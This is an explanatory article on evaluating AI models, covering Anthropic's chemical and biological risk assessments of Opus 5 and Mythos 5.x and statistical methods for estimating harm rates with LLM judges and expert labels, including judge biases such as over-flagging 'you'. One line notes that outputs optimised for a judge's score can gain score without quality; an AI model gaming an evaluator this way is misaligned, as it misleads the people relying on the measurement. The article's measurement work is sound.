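Anthropic ran only automated tests on Opus 5, released in July 2026. It skipped red teaming and uplift trials because it did not think the model went beyond Claude Mythos 5, an earlier and generally stronger model. In one test, Opus 5 had to predict and design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. An outside biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics, graded the results against unpublished data, so the score did not depend on an LLM judge. On average, Opus 5 scored higher than at least three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test. Anthropic calls such a test a necessary but insufficient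 early indicator of the ability to design novel sequences.

Across the automated tests, Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower because of how the two models handled longer, less tidy work. In a small experiment, each model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 had one run and delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs and got stuck checking its own work in both. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one run, after abandoning part of the goal, and nothing in the other.

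Three runs are very few. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. The description of how Opus 5 failed is probably better evidence than the count, because endless self-checking is a specific weakness that the researchers report seeing several times, though readers outside the company can't verify this.

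The conclusion about Opus 5 also depends on the assessment of Mythos 5, so any mistake in that assessment would carry over. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Expert judgement mattered even more for the successor, Mythos 5.1. A commentary on its system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, complains that the CB-2 evaluations have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", because models keep getting top scores on the formal tests. This is a bit unfair to the experts, who can notice that a model's plan is unworkable even if a fixed test has no question that would reveal it. But there are few such experts, and outsiders can't easily check their reasons.

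An outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably does not cross the threshold. Its main concern is that the conclusion depends mostly on subjective work by perhaps fewer than ten experts, with just three on chemical weapons. It also questions whether one automated test showed the model's full ability, because it estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources.

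Three experts can establish little, even when they agree. If they were drawn at random from everyone qualified and all agreed that the model fell short, the formula behind the rule of three shows that up to 63% of qualified experts could still disagree. With ten unanimous experts, the limit would be 26%. Real red-teamers are not a random draw, and whether a model crosses a threshold shouldn't be settled by a vote, so the true uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

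The review recommends that Anthropic enlist more experts and let third parties with access to the non-public data verify its main claims. Outside verification would probably help more. A few extra experts would still be a small group chosen by Anthropic, while an independent assessor could check whether the experts' notes support the conclusion.

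## Estimating a rate from many judge scores and few expert labels

The company may want to publish a figure, such as the share of conversations in which its chatbot urges a user to cut off friends or family. The true share is 1%, but the raw judge rate is 3.87%. The experts could read a random sample without using the judge, which would give an unbiased estimate with a fairly wide margin of error. Several methods use expert labels to remove the judge's bias and the judge's scores to narrow the margin. They narrow it much less than people tend to hope, unless the company also uses the judge's scores to choose which conversations the experts read.

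### Running the formula backwards

The raw judge rate is, on average, J × θ + (1 − specificity), where θ is the base rate. Subtracting the false alarms and dividing by J recovers θ:

θ = (raw judge rate + specificity − 1) / J

The company's corrected rate is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 0.0087 / 0.87 = 0.01, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

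The company has to estimate specificity from a validation sample, and a small error in that estimate can change the corrected rate a lot. Measuring 98% instead of 97% would give a corrected rate of 2.1%, while measuring 96% would give −0.15%, which is impossible.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty:

Var(θ̂) = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

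Here r is the raw judge rate over n conversations, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ harmless conversations, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones. If the company uses 500 harmless and 200 harmful conversations, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.0000004, 0.0000570 and 0.00000005. Dividing their sum by J² gives 0.000076, whose square root is 0.0087. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or ±1.7 percentage points around an estimate of 1%.

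That interval runs from zero to 2.7%, so the company couldn't say whether the pattern exists. Judging a million more conversations or finding more harmful examples would barely narrow it, because over 99% of the variance comes from the specificity term. To reach ±0.5 percentage points, the company would need about 6,300 harmless conversations with expert labels.

If experts labelled 500 random conversations and ignored the judge, the margin would be about ±0.9 points, roughly half that of the corrected estimate. The correction works much better for common patterns. If half of all conversations were harmful, the margin would be ±2.5 points with this judge and 250 labels of each kind, compared with ±4.4 points with 500 random human labels alone.

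Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge scores. If the judge is equally accurate on positive and negative items, the correction doesn't beat human labels at any base rate unless the judge is right at least 85% of the time. At a base rate of 1%, the judge has to be right about 99% of the time. They tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to help.

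Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the measurements. With a J of 0.3, the margin of error would be more than three times as wide as the measurements alone imply. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges marking maths and biology answers and found values from 0.09 to 0.67.

The correction's main advantage is that the validation sample can contain any mix of harmful and harmless conversations. The sample of 1,200 with 200 harmful cases would work, even though one in six of its conversations is harmful, compared with one in a hundred in the collection. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in the sample and the collection. If the harmful examples in the sample were unusually blatant, the measured sensitivity would be too high and the corrected rate too low. This assumption is even riskier when the correction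 is applied to a different chatbot.

### Prediction-powered inference

There is a way to correct the raw rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample of the collection, and the company works out how far off the judge was, on average, in that sample. It then adds this average error to the raw rate:

estimate = raw judge rate + average of (expert's label − judge's label)

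with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI. In a random 3,000 conversations, the judge would typically miss 3 cases and raise 89 false alarms. The average error is (3 − 89) / 3,000, or −2.87 points, and 3.87% − 2.87 points is 1%.

PPI needs no assumption about how the judge errs, but it does need the labelled conversations to be a random sample of the collection. In the sample of 1,200, the judge missed 20 cases and raised 30 false alarms, so its average error was only −0.83 percentage points. PPI would therefore estimate the rate at 3.04%, three times the true rate. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction largely for this reason. In their simulations, PPI became biased whenever the validation sample and the collection had different base rates, while Rogan–Gladen did not, as long as the judge's error rates stayed the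 same.

With 3,000 random labels, PPI has a margin of error of ±0.63 points, compared with ±0.36 using the labels alone. The judge makes the estimate less precise because its frequent false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

estimate = average expert label in the sample + λ × (raw judge rate in the collection − raw judge rate in the sample)

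The weighted estimate is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the experts' labels when λ = 0. Suppose the experts' sample of 3,000 conversations happens to contain 35 harmful ones instead of the expected 30, and 136 that the judge flagged instead of the expected 116. The experts' labels alone give 1.17%. The 20 extra flags suggest that the sample contains too many suspicious conversations, so the estimate should be lower. Ordinary PPI subtracts a full case for each extra flag, which lowers the estimate too far, to 0.50%. Only about 23% of flagged conversations are harmful, so λ should be about 0.23, which gives 1.01%.

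Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, the best weighting is equivalent in large samples to a simpler calculation. The evaluator finds the share of harmful conversations among those flagged and among those not flagged, then averages the two shares in proportion to the sizes of these groups in the whole collection. They also prove that, with a random labelled sample, ordinary PPI always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that the weighted version has a lower variance still. In the company's case, weighting reduces the margin to ±0.32 points.

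They tested the methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the votes. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide for ordinary PPI and 27 to 30 for the weighted version. But a tenth of the votes was only 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models, and by the usual formula, that many human labels alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The weighted version was by far the best of the three ways to use these judges, but there is little sign that using them improved on the human labels alone.

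The weighted version is guaranteed to do no worse than human labels alone only in large samples, because the evaluator also has to estimate λ from the labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels needed to avoid doing worse in *No Free Lunch*. For data that follow a bell curve, it must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. That minimum is 0.2 with 27 labels and 0.1 with 102. Yes-or-no labels for a rare harm don't follow a bell curve, and the company should be more cautious with them, since a random 100 conversations would probably include one harmful case or none.

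Evaluators with few labels can also accept a little bias in return for less noise. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the base rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled sample. In their tests this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they also divided the items by the judge's confidence. The method is useful for tracking a product from week to week but less suitable for certifying a rate, because if a true error rate lies outside its range, the estimate is biased and more judge scores won't remove the bias.

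### How many labels a judge can save

Any method that labels conversations at random runs into a limit, which Dorner and colleagues proved. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the expert's label and the judge's label across conversations. A ρ of 1 means that the judge's label determines the expert's exactly, and 0 means that it is no help in predicting it. For yes-or-no labels,

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [r(1 − r)]

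which for the company is 0.757 × 0.0099 / 0.0372, or about 0.20.

The variance of a human-only estimate comes from the luck of which conversations land in the sample. The judge's scores can remove the part of that luck which they predict, and that part is ρ². The rest, 1 − ρ², remains however many conversations the judge scores. So each expert label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can beat this if it uses only the labels and the scores, and that the weighted version of PPI reaches it as the number of scores grows.

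The company's limit is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, so its 3,000 labels with the judge could give at most the precision of about 3,750 labels alone. At the prices in the Rwandan study, those 750 extra labels would cost about $7,000 from doctors, while running the judge on 100,000 conversations would cost $12,000. If the company planned to label at random and wanted only this rate, it would save money by not using a judge. Choi and colleagues also compare human-only and judge-assisted estimates at equal precision, counting both the total cost and the number of human labels.

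The better-known part of the result limits the saving to twofold when the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's score, which is the share of the system's outputs that are good. A judge whose agreement is below that score makes more mistakes than the system does, and those mistakes obscure the system's failures.

For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also makes ten mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and one expert label combined with the judge's scores is as informative as 1.8 expert labels alone. As the system's failures become rarer, if the judge still makes as many mistakes as the system, this best-case figure rises toward 2 without reaching it.

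Dorner and colleagues present the limit as a problem for testing new models that may be better than their judges, but it applies just as much to rare harms. The company's chatbot is harmless in 99% of conversations, so a saving of more than twofold would be possible only if the judge agreed with the experts on more than 99% of them, and the company's judge agrees on 96.9%.

A judge can exceed the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. An extended version of the theorem limits the saving in expert labels to a factor of 2/ε for a judge that makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, where ε is at most 1. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes could therefore reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of 20. Giving the judge a reference answer or a detailed list of requirements to check might make that possible.

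Dorner and colleagues tested their result on three benchmarks, with models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the judge answered each question itself and marked the other model right if the two answers matched. Judge scores could cut the number of expert labels needed by less than half, and often by much less, except when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The possible reduction was also less than half on MT-Bench and TruthfulQA. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the reduction was slightly more than half for a model only 5% less accurate, but not for models about as strong as the judge or stronger.

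MMLU is a hard case for a judge because marking an answer takes as much knowledge as giving one. If the evaluated model can correctly answer every question the judge can, and more, the judge adds only its own errors on yes-or-no questions, and using it reduces the number of expert labels needed by at most 12.5%. Newer judges will do better on those questions, but so will the models they evaluate.

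### Labelling by verdict

All of this assumes that the experts read a uniform random sample. In a random sample of 3,000 of the company's conversations, only about 116 are flagged, but they include most of the harmful ones. Those 116 account for nearly 90% of the variance in the weighted estimate. Almost all of the other 2,884 are harmless, so the experts spend most of their time confirming that harmless conversations are harmless.

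The company can instead divide the collection into flagged and unflagged conversations and choose how many to draw at random from each. This is *stratified sampling*, and the groups are strata. Suppose the experts read 500 of the 3,870 flagged conversations and 2,500 of the 96,130 unflagged ones. The estimate is

0.0387 × (share of the 500 that are harmful) + 0.9613 × (share of the 2,500 that are harmful)

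Each group's variance is its share of the collection squared, times p(1 − p) divided by the number of labels, where p is the share of the group that is harmful:

- flagged: 0.0387² × 0.2326 × 0.7674 / 500 = 0.00000053
- unflagged: 0.9613² × 0.00104 × 0.99896 / 2,500 = 0.00000038

The sum is 0.00000092 and its square root is 0.00096, so the margin is ±0.19 points. With 3,000 random labels and no judge, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 / 3,000 = 0.0000033, and the margin is ±0.36 points.

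| Method, with 3,000 expert labels | What it assumes | 95% margin around 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation sample and the collection | ±0.72 points |
| PPI | The labelled conversations are a random sample of the collection | ±0.63 points |
| Human labels alone | The same as PPI | ±0.36 points |
| Weighted PPI | The same as PPI, with enough labels to estimate the weight | ±0.32 points |
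| 500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged | Random sampling within each group, and known group sizes | ±0.19 points |

(The Rogan–Gladen figure uses a random sample, with 30 harmful and 2,970 harmless conversations. All five margins ignore a small gain from having read 3% of the collection.)

With human labels alone, the company would need about 10,800 random conversations to match the last row. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 3.6, although the theorem's limit for this judge is 1.25. The saving can exceed that limit because the theorem covers only methods that use the judge's scores after a random draw has settled which conversations the experts read. Here the scores affect the draw. Dorner and colleagues state that their results are about uniform sampling.

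The limit still applies within each group, but the judge's verdicts can't add any further saving there because every conversation in a group has the same verdict. The judge helps only by showing where the experts' time is best used. Dorner and colleagues tested a different stratification, with the 57 subjects of MMLU as the groups, and measured what a judge added to ordinary stratified sampling. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the saving never exceeded twofold in any subject. When a stronger model judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded twofold in at most six subjects. Dividing by subject separates likely failures from likely successes far less sharply than dividing by verdict.

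The ±0.19 is a little optimistic because it depends on very few harmful conversations that the judge missed. The sample of 2,500 unflagged conversations would contain 2.6 on average, and none about 7% of the time. Suppose the experts find 116 harmful conversations among the flagged and 3 among the unflagged. The estimate is then 1.01%, and an interval that allows for the small count of 3 runs from about 0.85% to 1.28%, extending further above the estimate than below it. This interval is calculated from separate 95% limits for the two groups, combining their distances from the estimate as the square root of the sum of squares. It is still much narrower than the 0.7% to 1.4% interval from finding 30 cases in 3,000 random conversations.

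The best split, called *Neyman allocation*, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). For the company, this means labeling about 1,040 flagged conversations and 1,960 unflagged ones, which gives a margin of ±0.17 points. But as *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes, the standard deviations must be known in advance, and the company doesn't know how many cases its judge has missed. If its guess is too low, it will read too few unflagged conversations and may find no missed cases. Keeping 2,500 labels in the unflagged group is safer and loses very little precision.

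The same idea works for grades and other scores. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) derive a version of the rule in which people label more items from groups where the model's errors vary more. They find that it consistently improves precision when the errors differ between groups.

### Why a poor judge can't bias the estimate

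The stratified estimate is valid even if the judge is terrible. The reason is easiest to see in a more general method, the *doubly robust* estimator, which Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends for planning human reviews. Her design has two stages. The judge scores every item, and then people review a random subset, in which each item has a known chance π of selection. Each item contributes

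- its predicted label, based on the judge's score, if nobody reviews it
- its predicted label plus (human label − predicted label) / π, if somebody does

and the estimate is the average of these contributions.

Suppose an expert would label a conversation 1, the prediction is 0.2, and the chance of review is one in ten. If the conversation isn't reviewed, it contributes 0.2. If it is reviewed, it contributes 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.1, which is 8.2. The average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8.2 = 1, which is the expert's label. Any other prediction would give the same average, because the prediction cancels out. A bad prediction makes the contributions vary more, which widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate.

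Statisticians call the method doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the chances of selection are right. In a medical study where patients drop out, both could be wrong, because the researcher has to guess why they left. Here the company sets the chances of selection, so it knows them exactly, and the method is valid even if the predictions are wrong.

In the stratified design, each flagged conversation has a 500 in 3,870 chance of expert review, so each one reviewed represents 7.74 conversations. Each unflagged one reviewed represents 38.5. The 116 harmful cases found among the flagged conversations therefore represent about 898, and the 3 found among the unflagged represent about 115. If the judge had flagged 3.87% of conversations at random, the design's estimate would still be right on average, and its margin would be ±0.38 points, only slightly wider than the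 ±0.36 from ignoring the judge.

This protection disappears if some items have no chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes several ways of choosing texts for people to label. One takes the texts on which the model is least confident, so people never review those above the cut-off and their labels can't correct the model's confident errors. Another chooses 10% of the sample uniformly at random and the rest with probabilities that depend on how likely the model is to be wrong. The random share gives every text some chance of review, and it ensures that no labeled text represents more than ten times as many others as it would in a uniform sample.

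The estimate also has to use each conversation's actual chance of being labeled. If the experts skip the longest conversations because they are short of time, the company no longer knows those chances.

Without the weights, 119 harmful conversations out of 3,000 would suggest a rate of nearly 4%. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) shows how to describe such a sample properly. For each type of score, its validation sample contained 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly across the judge's grades. The experts saw neither the model's name nor the judge's grade. The paper states that the resulting figures describe the judge's performance on that sample, not its average agreement over the whole benchmark.

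### Planning the number of reviews

Kim's main purpose is to work out how many human reviews a study needs before it begins. The evaluator first calculates n*, the number of random labels that would give the desired margin without a judge. If the judge scores N items and the human reviewers see a uniform random subset of them, the number of reviews needed is

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²)]

If n* is 200 and the judge is very good, with a ρ² of 0.7, the evaluator needs 65 human reviews alongside 2,000 judge scores. As the number of judge scores, N, grows, the number of reviews, n, falls toward n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, but can't go below it. This is the limit Dorner and colleagues found, expressed as a number of labels. Adding judge scores therefore reduces the reviews needed mainly when the judge is good, and the reduction gets smaller as N grows. With n* at 100, going from 200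 scores to 400 cuts the reviews from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

To estimate a rate of about 1% to within ±0.2 percentage points without a judge, the company would need expert labels for about 9,500 randomly chosen conversations. With 100,000 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.20, the formula gives about 7,700. If the company sampled flagged and unflagged conversations separately, labeling five unflagged ones for every flagged one, it would need about 2,700.

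Kim also considers groups, but reports much smaller savings. Reviewing the groups at different rates saved at most 12.9% of reviews when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3. Her formula assumes that human labels vary equally within every group, which is reasonable if the groups are, say, different aspects of empathy that reviewers rate. The assumption is far from true when conversations are grouped by the judge's verdict on a rare harm, because the labels vary a great deal among flagged conversations and hardly at all among the rest.

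The plan depends on an estimate of ρ² from a pilot. If the pilot is too small or unlike the full collection, it may overestimate ρ², and the study will have too few reviews. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The problem is worse than she implies for a rare harm, because a random pilot of 200 conversations would contain about two cases. The company would do better to label a few hundred flagged conversations first, then decide how many unflagged ones to label based on the largest number of missed cases it considers plausible. It should exclude the pilot labels from the final estimate unless it planned from the start to include them.

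These margins don't account for mistakes by the experts, and Kim says her method doesn't address unreliable reviewers. Such mistakes matter a great deal at low rates. If the experts wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 200 as harmful, the estimate would rise from 1% to about 1.5%, an increase of more than twice the stratified design's margin. The experts would have marked only about 130 of the 3,000 conversations "yes", so a second expert could read all of these blind, mixed with some that the first marked "no", in about two days.

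## When the judge's errors produce the pattern

Once the company knows how common a behaviour is, it will probably ask where it is most common. Suppose it studies a milder problem, the chatbot taking a user's side in a quarrel after hearing only one version of it, and compares daytime conversations with late-night ones. If people bring up quarrels more often at night, more of the harmless night-time conversations will resemble the pattern, and the judge will wrongly flag more of them. Here is an example with invented numbers.

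| | Daytime | Night |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 94% |
| Real cases flagged, as a share of all conversations | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| False alarms, as a share of all conversations | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Raw judge rate | 6.4% | 10.2% |

The true rates are identical, but the judge's figures make the problem look about 60% more common at night. False alarms account for the whole 3.8-point gap.

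Collecting more conversations makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. The true gap is zero. With 100 conversations from each period, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.8 to 11.4 points, so a careful analyst would report no clear difference. With 1,000 from each, it runs from 1.4 to 6.2 and excludes zero. With 100,000 from each, it runs from 3.6 to 4.0.

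An ordinary test of the judge wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a validation sample with equal numbers from both periods, the judge would be right 95.7% of the time, with 90% sensitivity and 96% specificity. Correcting both raw rates with those pooled figures would widen the gap to 4.4 points.

Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink a real gap to J times its true size, but they can't create one. Errors that differ between groups can create a gap, hide one or reverse it. If the true daytime rate were 8%, the judge's rates would be 9.0% for daytime and still 10.2% for night, putting the two periods in the wrong order. For an uncommon behaviour, differences in specificity distort the gap most, because specificity applies to the harmless conversations, which are the large majority. A 4-point difference in sensitivity would have moved the gap by only 0.2 points.

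### How the word "you" made discussions look more hostile

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, October 2026) found this problem in a very large collection. Earlier research had reported that online discussions become more toxic as replies accumulate, that longer discussions are more toxic, and that toxic comments attract toxic replies. Most of that work scored toxicity with Perspective, an automated Google tool. Google is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, and language models will probably replace it. Yue tested whether language models would find the same patterns.

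The data were 1.25 million comments on news articles, in about 271,000 reply threads. Crowd raters, usually four per comment, had already labelled every comment, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic. The table compares the crowd's labels with labels from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and from Detoxify, an older classifier set to flag the same number of comments as the crowd did.

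| | Crowd | Haiku | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in toxicity per reply level | −0.12 points | +0.93 points | +0.01 points |
| Change in a thread's toxic share when its length doubles | +0.15 points | +1.93 points | +0.22 points |
| Risk that a reply is toxic if the comment above it is toxic, relative to the risk if it isn't | 2.39 times | 1.80 times | 2.70 times |

With Haiku's labels, discussions clearly escalate. With the crowd's labels, they calm down very slightly.

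Some of the other differences arise because Haiku flags 22% of comments and the crowd only 7.6%. Lowering the crowd's vote threshold until it flagged as many comments as Haiku raised the thread-length figure to +0.71 and reduced the figure for toxic replies to 1.60. The change per reply level was still slightly negative, at −0.07, so Haiku's higher flagging rate doesn't explain the escalation.

To separate labelling error from the commenters' behaviour, the researchers split the judge's trend into parts:

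judge's trend = J × human trend + trend in false alarms + trend in correct flags

J × human trend is what would remain if the judge's errors were unrelated to a comment's place in the discussion. The other two parts measure how the rates of false alarms and correct flags change deeper in a thread. For Haiku, the sum is roughly −0.06 + 0.95 + 0.04 = 0.93, so false alarms account for nearly all of the rise. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku's flag rate rose by 1.02 points per reply level. The same test of a single crowd rater against the other raters gave a rise of 0.01.

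The main cause was second-person address. Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments that contained no "you", "your" or similar word, and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. These words are also more common deeper in a thread. They appear in 23% of harmless comments at the start of a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. Among comments with the same number of these words, Haiku's false alarms did not rise with depth.

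People may also say "you" more when they disagree, so the researchers changed second-person pronouns to third-person ones in a subset of about 61,000 comments and left everything else alone. Haiku had labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Changing the pronouns removed 67% of Haiku's distortion of the depth trend, and all of it when the researchers compared comments only within the same thread.

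Haiku probably seldom detected real hostility that the crowd missed. Even among comments where no rater had marked toxicity, insult or anything similar, its flag rate rose from 8% for comments without a "you" to 43% for those with four or more. A separate group of raters, who could see the comment above each reply, also found no escalation. However, no people rated the rewritten comments, and "you" explains only part of the distortion. When Haiku was also shown the comment above, its distortion among replies increased from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, and rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of it.

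Haiku's kappa with the crowd was also low, at about 0.25 compared with 0.43 for a single rater, so a routine validation should have raised doubts. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd did, about a third of the distortion remained. No tool with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend or produced a significant trend that was absent from the crowd's labels.

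Higher agreement is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that a judge's trend is accurate. Of the seven language models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed best with the crowd when all seven flagged comments at the crowd's rate, but it also distorted the depth trend most. Yue also proves that a judge with a kappa of 0.9 could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Using Haiku's overall error rates to correct its trend made the trend less accurate, raising it from 0.93 to 2.02.

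Much as in the invented example, Haiku's results matched the crowd's less often in larger samples. In random samples of about 10,000 comments, Haiku's statistical result for escalation (a significant rise, a significant fall or neither) differed from the crowd's 70% of the time. In samples of 50,000, it always differed.

Haiku also over-flagged text containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, though less so when its question was suited to the site. In conversations between people and a chatbot, a single "you" did not affect its false alarms. The company's judge may therefore not have this fault, but it could easily have another that nobody has looked for.

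### Trying another model or prompt

*Large Language Model Hacking* is the most extensive study of how often such errors change a conclusion in practice. It covers 37 labelling tasks from social science. One task is to label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and a researcher might use the labels to compare Conservative manifestos with Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues ran 2,361 such comparisons with human labels, then repeated each with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task.

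The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Random labels did so in only 8%, so most of GPT-4o's false findings can't be due to noise. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

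Part of this happens because the paper bases its conclusions on whether a p-value is below 0.05, so a few changed labels can reverse a borderline result. False positives reached nearly 70% when the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05. But errors remained common far from that threshold, and even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate of the difference's size was off by 41% on average.

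A researcher who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the comparisons without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68% at least one reversed it. The 94% is not very surprising, because each comparison had at least 90 combinations. Ninety independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. These figures are a good reason to choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and to report every combination tried.

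Better labelling helped less than one might expect. In one task, some combinations reached an F1 score of 93% and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Neither passing the alternative annotator test nor high agreement among the human labellers guaranteed correct conclusions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well make fewer mistakes, but the Haiku results suggest the problem persists.

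### Length, style, position, family and leniency

Any feature that affects a judge's verdict without affecting quality can produce a false pattern if it is more common in one group than in another. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges for 12 such influences. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one and gave the other an irrelevant advantage, such as extra length or attractive formatting. They measured each influence by the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

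| Advantage given to the worse answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More length | 11% | 31% | 13% |
| Attractive formatting | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| First position | 10% | 9% | 25% |
| A claim that most people prefer it | 20% | 9% | 23% |

These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because some wrong verdicts also became correct. Across all 12 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong ones to correct, so its accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, a much older model, fell from 69% to 48%. Accuracy on the original pairs predicted these weaknesses poorly. Of two judges that were both right 83% of the time, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%.

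Newer judges have similar problems. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave three models pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair also had source labels or other citation-like formatting. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time, although a tie was an option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 51% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. Source labels had a much stronger effect than extra text, so length alone didn't explain the preference.

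Position is the easiest of these influences to deal with, because the evaluator controls the order. Showing each pair in both orders, or in a random order, stops position from favouring one group. Length and formatting are harder to deal with, since a longer answer may really be better.

A judge's preference for its own model family is even harder to measure, and Zhou and colleagues didn't include it among the 12 influences they tested. If a GPT judge scores GPT answers above Claude answers, either the judge is biased or the answers are better. To tell which, the evaluator has to compare the judge's scores with blind expert scores for each family. If the judge scores one family half a point higher than the experts do but matches them on the other, it has a half-point bias toward the first.

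A judge that is equally lenient to everyone leaves the ranking unchanged, but leniency varies a lot between judges. In the Rwandan study, GPT-5 was mostly too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly too lenient. An evaluator who used one for the first half of a collection and the other for the second would find a change in quality even if there was none.

Leniency can also change the size of a trend. Yue compared two older classifiers at their usual settings, where one flagged 3.8% of news comments as toxic and the other 37.3%. Each time the number of comments on an article doubled, the toxic share rose by 0.15 points with the first classifier and 1.58 points with the second. When both were set to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the increases were 0.32 and 0.34 points, almost exactly the same as with the crowd's labels.

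More generally, outputs optimised for a judge's score can gain score without gaining quality.

### When instructions against bias produce ties

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore whatever misleads it. Zhao and colleagues tried this with citations, using five increasingly strict prompts. The mildest was just a question about which answer was better, and the strictest required a tie under certain conditions. When the two answers had the same content, the stricter prompts led the judges to call mostly ties, as intended.

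The side effect appeared in a test on 100 other pairs. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but a necessary step in the supporting evidence was missing or weakened in the one with citations. Two people compared the answers independently, and both preferred the complete one in 91 of the 100 pairs. With the mildest prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude also preferred the complete answer every time. With the second-strictest prompt, which put correctness first, Claude preferred it 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%, and they called the rest ties. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 2% of the time.

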